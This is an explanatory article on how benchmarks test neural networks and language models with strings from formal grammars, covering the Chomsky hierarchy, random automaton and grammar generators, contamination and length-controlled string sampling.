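# Testing AI architectures on unseen strings from formal grammars: how the benchmarks are built and where they go wrong

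## Formal languages as a test of neural networks

A formal language is a set of strings, which need not mean anything, defined by an exact rule. For example, all sequences of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s form a formal language, as do all sequences of correctly nested brackets. Since the late 1980s, researchers have trained neural networks on samples from such languages and then tested them on strings outside the sample. The main advantage of this method over tests in English or French is that a short program can produce as many new test strings as the tester wants, each with the right answer attached. Testing on new strings should show whether a network has learned the rule or only memorized its training examples.

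### Strings, grammars and automata

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, usually written Σ. A *string* is a finite sequence of these symbols, Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ, and a *language* is any subset of Σ*. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, warn that these familiar words can mislead. A grammar that accepts "cat" and rejects "katze" contains information only about sequences of symbols, not about what they mean.

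A tester can list every string in a finite language, but defining an infinite one takes a *grammar*, a finite set of rewriting rules that produces every string of the language and no others. For example, the rules S → aSb and S → ab generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. S is a placeholder (a *nonterminal*) that must be replaced before the string is finished. Applying the first rule twice and the second once gives S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aaabbb. Computer scientists call this language aⁿbⁿ because each string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

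An *automaton* is an abstract machine that reads a finished string and accepts or rejects it. The simplest is the *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA). It consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol. The machine reads the string from left to right and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, a DFA that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state on every 1, stays in the same state on every 0, and accepts if it finishes in "even". On 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, and rejects. This task is usually called *parity*, although *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) uses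 that name for strings with an odd number of 1s, which changes only the accepting state.

A DFA has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ. Suppose a DFA with k states did recognise the language. The k + 1 strings a, aa, aaa and so on outnumber the states, so two of them, say aⁱ and aʲ, must leave the machine in the same state. It must then accept both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or reject both, although only aⁱbⁱ belongs to the language. More states can let a DFA handle larger values of n, but the same argument applies for any k.

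### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the form of the rules that generate them. Each form corresponds to a type of automaton with its own kind of memory. In the table, capital letters are nonterminals, a is a symbol of the alphabet, and Greek letters are strings that can mix nonterminals and alphabet symbols (γ must not be empty).

| Level | Form of the rules | Automaton | Memory | Example |
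|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A → a, A → aB | Finite automaton | Current state only | Even number of 1s |
| Context-free | A → α | Pushdown automaton | Adds a stack | aⁿbⁿ, balanced brackets |
| Context-sensitive | αAβ → αγβ | Linear bounded automaton | Adds a tape in proportion to the input | w#w |
| Recursively enumerable | γ → α | Turing machine | Adds an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

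A *pushdown automaton* is a finite automaton with a stack, which Fitch and Friederici compare to a pile of cafeteria trays where only the top one is within reach. To check aⁿbⁿ, the machine adds a tray for each a, removes one for each b, and accepts if the pile runs out just as the string ends. It can check balanced brackets in the same way, but with several types of bracket the stack must also record the type of each open bracket, so that ([]) passes and ([)] does not. The languages of balanced brackets are called *Dyck languages*, and Dyck-n has n types of bracket. Limiting the nesting depth makes a Dyck language regular. Butoi and colleagues include one with two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, which allows only fifteen different stacks, so a DFA can keep one state for each.

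The language w#w contains every string of 0s and 1s followed by the marker # and an exact copy, such as 001#001. A stack returns symbols in reverse order, so it can be used to check the mirror image 001#100 but not the copy. A linear bounded automaton can move back and forth over its tape and compare the halves symbol by symbol. At the top level of the Chomsky hierarchy, some languages have no program that gives the right answer for every string, because no program can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts. Benchmarks that include this level use finite tasks instead. For example, in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask a model to trace the steps of a given machine.

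Each level contains the ones below it, so "a context-free task" in this literature normally means one that is context-free but not regular. A network that counts well may succeed on a context-sensitive language and fail on a context-free one, so the levels do not rank tasks by their difficulty for a network. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a finite automaton with a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. This machine can recognise aⁿbⁿ and also aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive, but it cannot recognise palindromes, which are context-free.

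No finite test can prove that a network has learned a context-free language. Every finite set of strings is regular, because a DFA can store it as a list, so the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy differ only in the infinite languages they include. Longer and more varied test strings can only make it less plausible that the network is relying on such a list.

### What a network has to do with the strings

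In *recognition*, the task described in the theory, the network reads a string and decides whether it belongs to the language. Training requires both positive strings (inside the language) and negative strings (outside it), and each string provides only one bit of training signal.

In *next-symbol prediction*, the network marks, at every position, all the symbols that could come next in a valid string. For aⁿbⁿ, either a or b can follow aa, only b can follow aab, and the string must end after aabb. *Language modelling* is similar, but the network trains only on the symbol that did come next and learns a probability for each candidate.

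*Transduction* means transforming one string into another, for example by reversing it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, chose it because there is no general way to build a finite and sufficient set of strings outside a language. A task's level in the hierarchy then depends on the transformation, not on the set of strings. The set of all strings of a's and b's is regular, and so is the set of their reversals, but reversing a string takes a stack. Butoi and colleagues object that Chomsky's hierarchy ranks recognisers, while transduction experiments concern a hierarchy of functions that theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues themselves say that their hierarchy is strictly one of transduction tasks. The choice affects how architectures compare, since Butoi and colleagues found that they ranked differently on several comparable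 tasks.

In *generation*, the network produces strings of its own. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) defines this precisely. A network generates a language if, for some threshold ε above zero, the language consists of exactly the strings in which the network gives every symbol, and the end of the string, a probability greater than ε. With a chat model, the tester can ask for a string of aⁿbⁿ with n = 5, or for the completion of a given beginning. "String generation" thus has two senses in this field, since the tester generates test strings from a grammar and the model generates strings as its answer.

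### The networks under test

A *simple recurrent network* (simple RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, by hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b). Here xₜ encodes the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and training sets the weights W, U and b. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that such networks recognise exactly the regular languages when their numbers have finite precision. The *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with gates that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. With the right gates open, the cell goes up or down by one at each symbol, so it works as a counter.

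The *transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models, processes the symbols of a string in parallel. At each position, it uses *attention* to compute a weighted combination of information from other positions, and it carries no running state from symbol to symbol. A *state-space model* carries a state forward, as an RNN does, but its update is linear in the previous state, which allows parallel computation during training.

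An architecture's *expressivity* is what it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and its training to favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. Delétang and colleagues give the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, a sequence with infinitely many possible continuations. A finite sample of strings likewise fits infinitely many rules, so a network's behaviour on new strings depends on its bias as well as on the data.

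### Unseen by whom, and out of which distribution

A string is unseen if it is absent from the training set. It is *out of distribution* (OOD) if it also comes from a different distribution than the training data. If the training strings have at most 40 symbols, a new 30-symbol string drawn in the same way is unseen but in distribution, while a 300-symbol string is OOD. The most common OOD test is for *length generalisation*, which is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training. Both "unseen" and "OOD" are relative to a particular training set, which the tester needs to specify.

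When a network is trained from scratch, testers know which strings it hasn't seen because they made the training set. Butoi and colleagues train on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and test on strings of up to 500. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) defines its test set as starting right after the longest training string. If training reached a¹⁷b¹⁷, testing starts at a¹⁸b¹⁸.

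Nobody outside the developer can inspect the corpus used to train a pretrained language model. Dong and colleagues' overview of the twelve models they tested lists training sizes of 14.8 to 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the open-weight models and no sizes for the closed ones. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, therefore remains possible, and for textbook languages such as aⁿbⁿ it is close to certain.

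To avoid testing a model on a language it has already seen, testers invent one and present it in the prompt. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, give the model a randomly drawn context-free grammar and ask whether the grammar generates a given string. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, show examples from a random three-state DFA and leave the model to work out the pattern. Both rely on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from rules or examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. Drawing at random from a large enough space makes it very unlikely that the model has met that particular grammar, but doesn't rule out general knowledge of grammars and parsing, which any large corpus is likely to contain. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell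 from the outside whether a model has detected a new pattern or the examples have merely steered it towards something it already knew.

### Architecture, trained model or system

If a network fails on w#w, the cause may be its architecture, its particular weights, or the lack of a tool that would have made the task trivial. Each explanation requires different evidence.

Testing a claim about an architecture requires training many networks, because training may fail from one random starting point and succeed from another. Delétang and colleagues therefore train each architecture from ten starting points and report the best score, which they consider a better sign of what the architecture can learn. Even if every run fails, this shows only that this kind of training did not find a solution, and a proof is needed to show that no setting of the weights would work.

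A pretrained model is the result of only one course of training, so it is weak evidence about its architecture. Dong and colleagues nevertheless call the low scores on context-sensitive tasks a "deep-seated architectural challenge". Their models differ in size, data and training as well as in design, and the overview lists neither size nor quantity of data for the closed ones. Elsewhere in the paper they attribute the limits to inefficiency rather than an absolute bound on capability, which fits their data better. Gupta and colleagues argue more carefully. Earlier work had shown that transformers trained specifically on automata with four to twelve states can learn to infer such languages from examples, so when much larger language models fail on automata with three states, the cause must be their training and not the transformer architecture itself.

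A transformer that answers at once has a fixed amount of computation per symbol, while one that first writes out intermediate steps can use its own output as working memory. Petty and colleagues draw on complexity theory to show that a transformer that writes out steps can in principle recognise any context-free language, provided that the number of steps grows with the size of the grammar and faster than the length of the string. A model's benchmark score therefore means little unless it is reported with how much the model could write before answering.

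Giving a model tools changes what the test measures. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. The models solved about 17% of them by reasoning in prose and about 17% by writing a program and tracing it themselves, but 49% when a Python interpreter ran the same program. None of these tasks tested formal languages, but the same point applies there, since a DFA simulator takes only a few lines of code. High accuracy from a model with an interpreter describes the combined system and doesn't show what the network could do alone.

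### From counters to pretrained models

Networks with an external stack date back to at least 1992. In 2001 Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, presented what they believed to be the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language. These networks were LSTM variants that learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ and generalized to values of n well beyond those in training.

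Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, given infinitely precise numbers and unlimited time. Weiss and colleagues pointed out that little of this power remains on a real computer. The proof stores a whole stack in one number, g. Pushing a 0 changes g to g/4 + 1/4, and a 32-bit number runs out of precision after about fifteen pushes. Weiss and colleagues therefore assumed finite precision and one step per input symbol. Under these conditions the LSTM can still count, but the gated recurrent unit, a similar design that many had treated as its equivalent, cannot. They trained both and found the same difference in practice.

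Delétang and colleagues widened the comparison to 15 tasks and 20,910 trained models, including networks with a built-in stack or tape. Lan and colleagues reviewed the studies since 2001 and found the results hard to compare, because the experimenters had used different success criteria, different sampling methods and test sets of very different sizes. Butoi and colleagues returned to plain recognition, using one procedure for 18 languages.

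From 2025 on, researchers turned to pretrained models. Gupta and colleagues and Petty and colleagues presented new languages in the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) used formal languages to distinguish recalling a training string from knowing the language it came from. In April 2026, Dong and colleagues tested twelve models released in 2024 or 2025 on 115 tasks across all four levels. The best model got fewer than a third of the tasks entirely right.

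## Drawing languages that a model cannot have seen

A textbook language such as aⁿbⁿ is a poor test of a pretrained model, because lecture notes and code repositories explain the language and how to check it by counting. The training data probably included this method, even if it probably didn't include a particular test string, such as 4,817 a's followed by 4,817 b's. Longer or odder strings don't help, because the same method works on them.

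Altering a familiar task is only a partly effective way to test a model on something new. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier work on novelty generally did this, changing one small aspect of a well-known problem such as addition. Such problems are often complex and seem easy only because they are so well known, so a model may fail the altered version because it is complex rather than because it is new. Gupta and colleagues instead define a space that contains every language of a certain difficulty and draw languages from it at random, which keeps them from favouring famous ones.

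### Counting three-state automata

Gupta and colleagues sample DFAs with three states over the alphabet a, b, c. Their program picks a start state at random, picks a random next state for each of the nine pairs of state and symbol, and marks each state as accepting with probability one half. It discards the machine if any state is unreachable, or if all the states accept or all reject.

Without the discards, each of the nine transitions can lead to any of the three states, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 transition functions. There are 2³ = 8 ways to mark the accepting states, so there are 157,464 machines with a fixed start state. State names don't affect which strings a machine accepts, so swapping the names of the two non-start states yields the same machine. This swap leaves 108 machines unchanged and sorts the other 157,356 into pairs. The number of distinct machines is therefore 78,678 + 108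 = 78,786, the figure that Gupta and colleagues report.

The number of languages is smaller, because different machines can accept the same strings. Every regular language has exactly one smallest DFA, apart from the names of its states, so we can count languages by counting the smallest DFAs. *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, gives estimates and some exact values for automata with n states. For an alphabet of three symbols, *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) gives 2 languages that need one state, 112 that need two and 41,928 that need three. The total is 42,042, slightly more than half of 78,786.

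These duplicates also skew the draw, so picking machines uniformly does not pick languages uniformly. After the discards, 47,790 machines remain, and 5,862 of them accept a language that needs at most two states. About one draw in eight yields one of only 112 such languages, and each of these comes up about 50 times as often, on average, as a language that needs all three states. The 112 include some of the most familiar regular languages, such as the strings with an even number of a's. A tester can correct the skew by reducing each machine to its smallest form and discarding those that lose states.

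Even drawing three-state languages uniformly couldn't make them new to a model. At 100 tokens each, examples of all 42,042 languages would take up about 4 million tokens, while the largest training set in Dong and colleagues' overview has 40 trillion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the space is too small to guarantee novelty, and claim only that their tasks are not biased towards well-known languages. They add that a pigeonhole argument would establish novelty for larger machines, because most of the languages would not fit into any training set. With n states and three symbols, there are about n³ⁿ × 2ⁿ / (n − 1)! automata, counting those that differ only in the names of their non-start states as one.

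| States | Automata over three symbols |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78,786 |
| 4 | about 45 million |
| 5 | about 41 billion |
| 6 | about 54 trillion |
| 7 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²⁷ |

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens would cover only one in 70 trillion ten-state automata, even if every token encoded a different one. Some automata recognize the same language, so there are fewer languages than automata, but still far too many for the corpus to cover more than a tiny fraction.

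*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a formula for this reasoning. If the benchmark contains n of M possible items and the training corpus contains N random draws from the same M, the chance that at least one test item is in the corpus is 1 − (1 − n/M)ᴺ, or roughly 1 − e^(−nN/M). For 1,000 ten-state automata and 40 trillion training items, the chance is about 1 in 70 billion. For 1,000 three-state languages, 1,000 random training items are enough to make an overlap virtually certain. The formula covers only accidental overlap because it assumes that the corpus is a random draw, but real corpora repeat famous languages many times and may contain a published benchmark in full.

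### A random generator for context-free grammars

Petty and colleagues apply the same idea to context-free grammars. The user of their generator sets four numbers: how many alphabet symbols, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules to use. A *lexical* rule replaces a nonterminal with a single alphabet symbol, and a *nonlexical* rule replaces it with two nonterminals. The program then takes four steps:

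1. It names the alphabet symbols t1, t2 and so on, and the nonterminals NT1, NT2 and so on, and adds a start symbol S.
2. It draws the lexical rules at random from all pairs of a nonterminal and an alphabet symbol.
3. It draws the nonlexical rules at random from all triples of nonterminals, where S may also appear on the left-hand side.
4. It trims the grammar by removing nonlexical rules that never lead to a lexical rule, and lexical rules that no derivation can reach.

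Suppose the program draws the lexical rules A → t1, B → t2 and D → t3 and the nonlexical rules S → A B, S → A C, B → A B and C → C A (letters replace the numbered nonterminals here). A derivation that contains C can never finish, because C always produces another C, so trimming removes C → C A and S → A C. Trimming also removes D → t3, because no rule produces D. The four remaining rules generate t1 t2, t1 t1 t2, t1 t1 t1 t2 and so on.

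That language is regular, even though the program draws context-free grammars. Drawing random rules of a given form doesn't guarantee a language that requires the corresponding level of the Chomsky hierarchy. The tester can't reliably filter out regular languages, because no algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether its language is regular.

Petty and colleagues measure a grammar's size after trimming, which can shrink it considerably. For their fixed benchmark, RELIC-500, they generated about 1,000 grammars in which all four numbers were under 500. They kept the 200 across which the four numbers were least correlated, which makes it easier to tell which of them affects a model's accuracy. Some correlation is unavoidable because, for example, every alphabet symbol needs at least one lexical rule. The correlation between the number of symbols and the number of lexical rules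 stayed at 0.54.

Their argument that repeats are extremely unlikely starts from a core grammar with n nonterminals, t alphabet symbols and 2n rules. In this core, S leads to every nonterminal, and every nonterminal can produce the symbol t1, so trimming removes nothing, whatever other rules are added. There are at least n³ possible nonlexical rules and nt possible lexical ones, which leaves at least n³ + nt − 2n optional rules outside the core. Each optional rule can be included or left out, so there are at least 2^(n³ + nt − 2n) grammars. With ten nonterminals and ten alphabet symbols, this is 2¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 10³²⁵. Each grammar can also be paired with any of tˡ strings of length l.

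The conclusion is sound, but this bound counts grammars, not languages. Each optional rule appears in half of the grammars counted, and almost all large grammars with rules this dense generate the same language, which contains every string of two or more symbols. RELIC-500's grammars are much sparser, so it is more relevant to count the ways to choose, say, 100 nonlexical rules for 50 nonterminals. There are 51 × 50 × 50 = 127,500 possible rules, and more than 10³⁵² ways to choose 100 of them. Some of these choices produce the same grammar after trimming and renaming, but accidental repeats are still effectively impossible except among very small grammars. A grammar trimmed to three or four rules could easily match a textbook exercise.

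A new grammar is useful in RELIC even if it generates a known language, because the model has to work from the rules in the prompt and cannot recall the answer from the language's name.

### Four levels of novelty

A test item can be new in several respects, and random drawing secures only some of them.

| What is new | Example | Does random drawing secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The string | a¹⁸b¹⁸ for a network trained up to a¹⁷b¹⁷ | Yes, if the strings are long enough |
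| The language | The language of a random ten-state DFA | Yes, if the space is large enough |
| The family of languages | A class of languages that no textbook describes | No |
| The task format | A kind of question about strings that the model has never practised | No |

A language can be new to a model even if the model has seen its strings. The string abcabc surely occurs in any large corpus, but a model cannot recall from training whether it belongs to a freshly drawn language.

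Testers can't get a new family by drawing at random, because they have to define a family before they can draw from it. Both generators draw from standard families, and RELIC's format is a textbook exercise. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for a model's familiarity with the task. In their view, success would show that a model can apply known solutions to new instances, but not that it can develop new ones.

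New languages are enough to show that a model can follow a set of rules it has never seen. Showing that it can work out a method for an unfamiliar kind of problem also requires a new family or format, which somebody has to invent. Dong and colleagues designed their 115 tasks by hand, which allows more unusual formats but means the designers' own preferences again influence the tasks.

The format can affect a model's accuracy even when the languages come from the same source. Gupta and colleagues described some of their automata to the models as houses whose rooms have red or green walls and portals to other rooms. On one of the two tasks, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 84% to 97%.

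### Soft contamination

Drawing at random from a large space rules out exact repeats, but training data can also contain items that look different from a test item but have the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such an item a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and they call training on these duplicates *soft contamination*.

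To find out how common semantic duplicates are, researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their corpus. The search covered all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. For each test problem, they then had a language model judge the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Standard decontamination filters mostly look for shared runs of words or characters, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

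Spiesberger and colleagues consider their prevalence figures lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the judge missed many true duplicates. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates among 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce several false matches, enough to give almost any problem "at least one" duplicate. The result therefore depends heavily on a second check, in which a stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs.

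To measure the effect on scores, they then split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar domain. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent. Both of these benchmarks had several kinds of semantic duplicate, and the table gives the results for regenerated stories in MuSR and paraphrased puzzles in ZebraLogic.

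| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on MuSR problems whose duplicates it had never seen, while its control score hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Fine-tuning on texts that merely resembled MuSR items had little effect. The evidence for shallowness is weaker than the evidence for the gain, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control, which could therefore have missed a transfer of skill. Fine-tuning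 on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, while duplicates of MBPP exercises raised both the benchmark and control scores, which suggests that the model had become better at programming in general.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to test a realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate, and accuracy on unseen MuSR items ended up 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning, in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. Because the rate applies to each item separately, the four duplicates for each of 125 items made up 5% of the training examples. The team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows only what duplicates at this rate would do to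 MuSR scores. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training.

### What this means for grammar tests

For a grammar test, the closest equivalent to soft contamination is training on other output from the same generator. A developer can use a public generator to make as many grammars as they like and mark the answers with a program, and none of these grammars needs to match one in the test. A model that learns a general parsing algorithm can solve every RELIC item, so a worked example that teaches the algorithm counts as a semantic duplicate of every item, even if the item's grammar is new.

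In the only direct test of this with RELIC, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned two small Gemma 3 models (1 billion and 4 billion parameters) on data from 100 of their grammars. Accuracy on the validation data did not improve significantly over five runs for each model. But the training examples contained only the prompt and the correct answer, and a yes or no gives a model little information about how to parse. In the MuSR experiments, the models trained on full reasoning traces that a stronger model had written. Petty and colleagues suggest that training on complete derivations might work better.

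Training may still have an effect, because transformers trained on automata learned to infer new ones in earlier work cited by Gupta and colleagues. The negative result for Gemma 3 is therefore probably due to small models and uninformative training examples, rather than evidence that training can't improve scores on grammar tests in general. Neither study covers the more important case of large models that practise on a generator by reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding correct answers. Spiesberger and colleagues list this kind of training among the gaps in their study.

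A model that improved at RELIC through practice would really be better at recognising strings from new grammars, and a claim limited to that skill would still be true. But its score would be weaker evidence of complex reasoning. Petty and colleagues present RELIC as a measure of such reasoning, partly because its scores correlate with those on general reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, and practice could raise the RELIC score without raising the others. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a control benchmark from the same domain, on which the model scores well above chance. For grammar tests, the control could present the same languages in a different format, such as automata instead of rewriting rules.

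### Fresh seeds, withheld generators and renamed symbols

The simplest remedy is to draw new languages for each evaluation by changing the generator's *seed*, the number that determines its random choices. RELIC-500 is public, so models trained after its release may have seen its items, but the generator can still produce new ones. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) objects that constantly updated benchmarks take a lot of work and make it hard to compare models over time. A generator removes most of the work. It also keeps the distribution of items constant, so scores from different draws are comparable if the draws are large.

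Testing models on many languages can be expensive, though. Petty and colleagues found that accuracy varied substantially between grammars of similar complexity, which is a reason to test many, but they spent about $15,000 on OpenAI's models alone. Gupta and colleagues tested open-weight models on 1,000 automata each but could afford only 30 for GPT-5, which left a 95% confidence interval about 12 points wide on one task. Fresh seeds also don't address the possibility that a model may have trained on other output from the same generator.

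Withholding the generator would make such practice harder. Gupta and colleagues suggest that benchmarking techniques might be best left unpublished to prevent overfitting, whether deliberate or not. But then other researchers can't check the test, an objection Al-Lawati and colleagues also make to private test sets. Secrecy also offers little protection when the family of languages is standard, since anyone can write a program that draws random automata or context-free grammars. A compromise is to publish the generator and keep the seed and size settings secret until the evaluation is over.

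Renaming symbols is easy and breaks the link to familiar strings. RELIC, for example, uses symbols such as t43 and NT97, which carry no meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study that used tasks resembling invented languages, built its rules on very rare English letter pairs where possible, so that matching text would be scarce in the training data. It acknowledges that full assurance would require a local model open to thorough inspection, perhaps even a custom-made one. However, renaming does not change a language's structure, which a model may still recognise.

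If a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, one of the automata that Gupta and colleagues examined accepts exactly the strings whose sum is divisible by 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked through 1,000 problems on this automaton without mentioning a sum or a modulus. This suggests that the 2024 model did not recognize the arithmetic rule behind the letters, but stronger models might.

A lower score after renaming is also hard to interpret. In a small study of natural-language questions, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) found that rewording lowered the average accuracy of six models by 5 to 7 points, which they attribute to reliance on familiar wording. With formal strings, new symbols can also change how the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that putting commas between the symbols, to make the tokens uniform, reduced accuracy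 on one of their tasks. A tester who renames symbols should therefore try several sets of names and check how the tokenizer splits each set.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more radical remedy: publishing test items in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. While a transformer reads a prompt, it stores numbers called *keys* and *values* for each token at each layer. It can begin its answer using only these numbers and one more vector, but ordinary training requires the original text. Benchmark creators would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and release only the stored numbers, which evaluators would then translate for other models.

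This works poorly for grammar tests because the translation between models is approximate, and one wrong symbol can change the right answer. The text may also be recoverable from the stored numbers. In a standard transformer, the first layer's keys and values for a token depend only on that token and its position, so anyone with the anchor model's weights could recover the question by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. For formal languages, it is easier to publish the old items in plain text and draw new ones.

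## Sampling valid strings and plausible invalid ones

After drawing a language, the tester needs strings that follow its rule and strings that break it. An infinite language has no typical string, so the tester must choose how likely each string is to appear, which affects what a network can learn. The invalid strings matter just as much for recognition, because a network can reject badly chosen ones without knowing the rule.

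### Why grammar sampling favours short strings

The simplest way to draw valid strings is to give each rule of the grammar a probability and apply rules at random until no nonterminals remain. Lan and colleagues build their training sets this way and keep repeated strings, so that a network can learn the probabilities as well as the strings. Suppose a grammar for aⁿbⁿ uses S → aSb and S → ab with equal probability. Each string aⁿbⁿ then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so about half of the draws are ab and a quarter are aabb. A training set of 1,000 draws contains only about ten different strings, and doubling its size adds about one more.

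The probabilities also depend on which grammar is used to generate the language. Adding the redundant rule S → aabb and giving each of the three rules a probability of 1/3 doesn't change the language, but it makes aabb the most common string, with a probability of 4/9.

Making S → aSb more likely gives longer strings on average, although ab remains the most common. But changing a weight can alter several properties of the data at once. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an automaton that produces either runs of a's or strings with an odd number of b's. Changing one weight changes both how often each kind appears and the average length. If a network does badly on the odd-b strings after seeing few of them, the cause could be their rarity, the shift in lengths or the difficulty of parity itself.

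### Choosing the length first

FLaRe, the benchmark that Butoi and colleagues built, gives every available length an equal chance. For a regular language, the method starts from a DFA without dead ends, so that every state can still lead to acceptance. It then takes three steps:

1. At each state, count the possible actions, which are the outgoing transitions and, if the state is accepting, stopping. Give each action the same probability.
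2. Find the lengths in the chosen range at which the language has any strings, and pick one of them uniformly at random.
3. Draw a string from this probabilistic machine, conditional on its having exactly the chosen length.

For example, a DFA for binary strings that never contain 11 needs a state A for the start and for strings that end in 0, and a state B for strings that end in 1. In A, the sampler adds 0, adds 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3. In B, it adds 0 or stops, each with probability 1/2. Without control over length, the strings average 1.7 symbols and only about one in a billion has 40, so it is impractical to keep drawing strings until one has that length.

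The program calculates Aᵢ and Bᵢ, the probabilities of stopping after exactly i more symbols from each of the two states. They start at A₀ = 1/3 and B₀ = 1/2, and the transitions give Aᵢ = (Aᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ₋₁)/3 and Bᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁/2.

| Symbols still to come | From state A | From state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5/18 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4/27 | 5/36 |
| 3 | 31/324 | 2/27 |
| 4 | 55/972 | 31/648 |

To draw a string of length 4, the program starts in A and reads 1 with probability (1/3 × 2/27) ÷ 55/972 = 24/55. That puts it in B with three symbols left, so it has to read 0. It returns to A with two symbols left and reads 1 with probability (1/3 × 1/6) ÷ 4/27 = 3/8, then has to read 0 and stop. The string 1010 therefore has probability 24/55 × 3/8 = 9/55.

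Butoi and colleagues calculate such tables with the *binning semiring*, which they take from Snæbjarnarson and colleagues. A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual laws of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction or division. Here each element is a list (v₀, v₁, v₂, …), in which vᵢ is the total probability of the paths that read exactly i symbols. Adding two lists adds the matching entries. Multiplying them joins two stretches of a path:

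(u ⊗ v)ᵢ = u₀vᵢ + u₁vᵢ₋₁ + … + uᵢv₀

The sum covers every way to divide i symbols between the two stretches. A transition with probability 1/3 becomes (0, 1/3, 0, …) because it reads one symbol, and stopping with probability 1/3 becomes (1/3, 0, 0, …). A standard algorithm for summing over all paths through an automaton, including the infinitely many that contain loops, then covers every length in one run.

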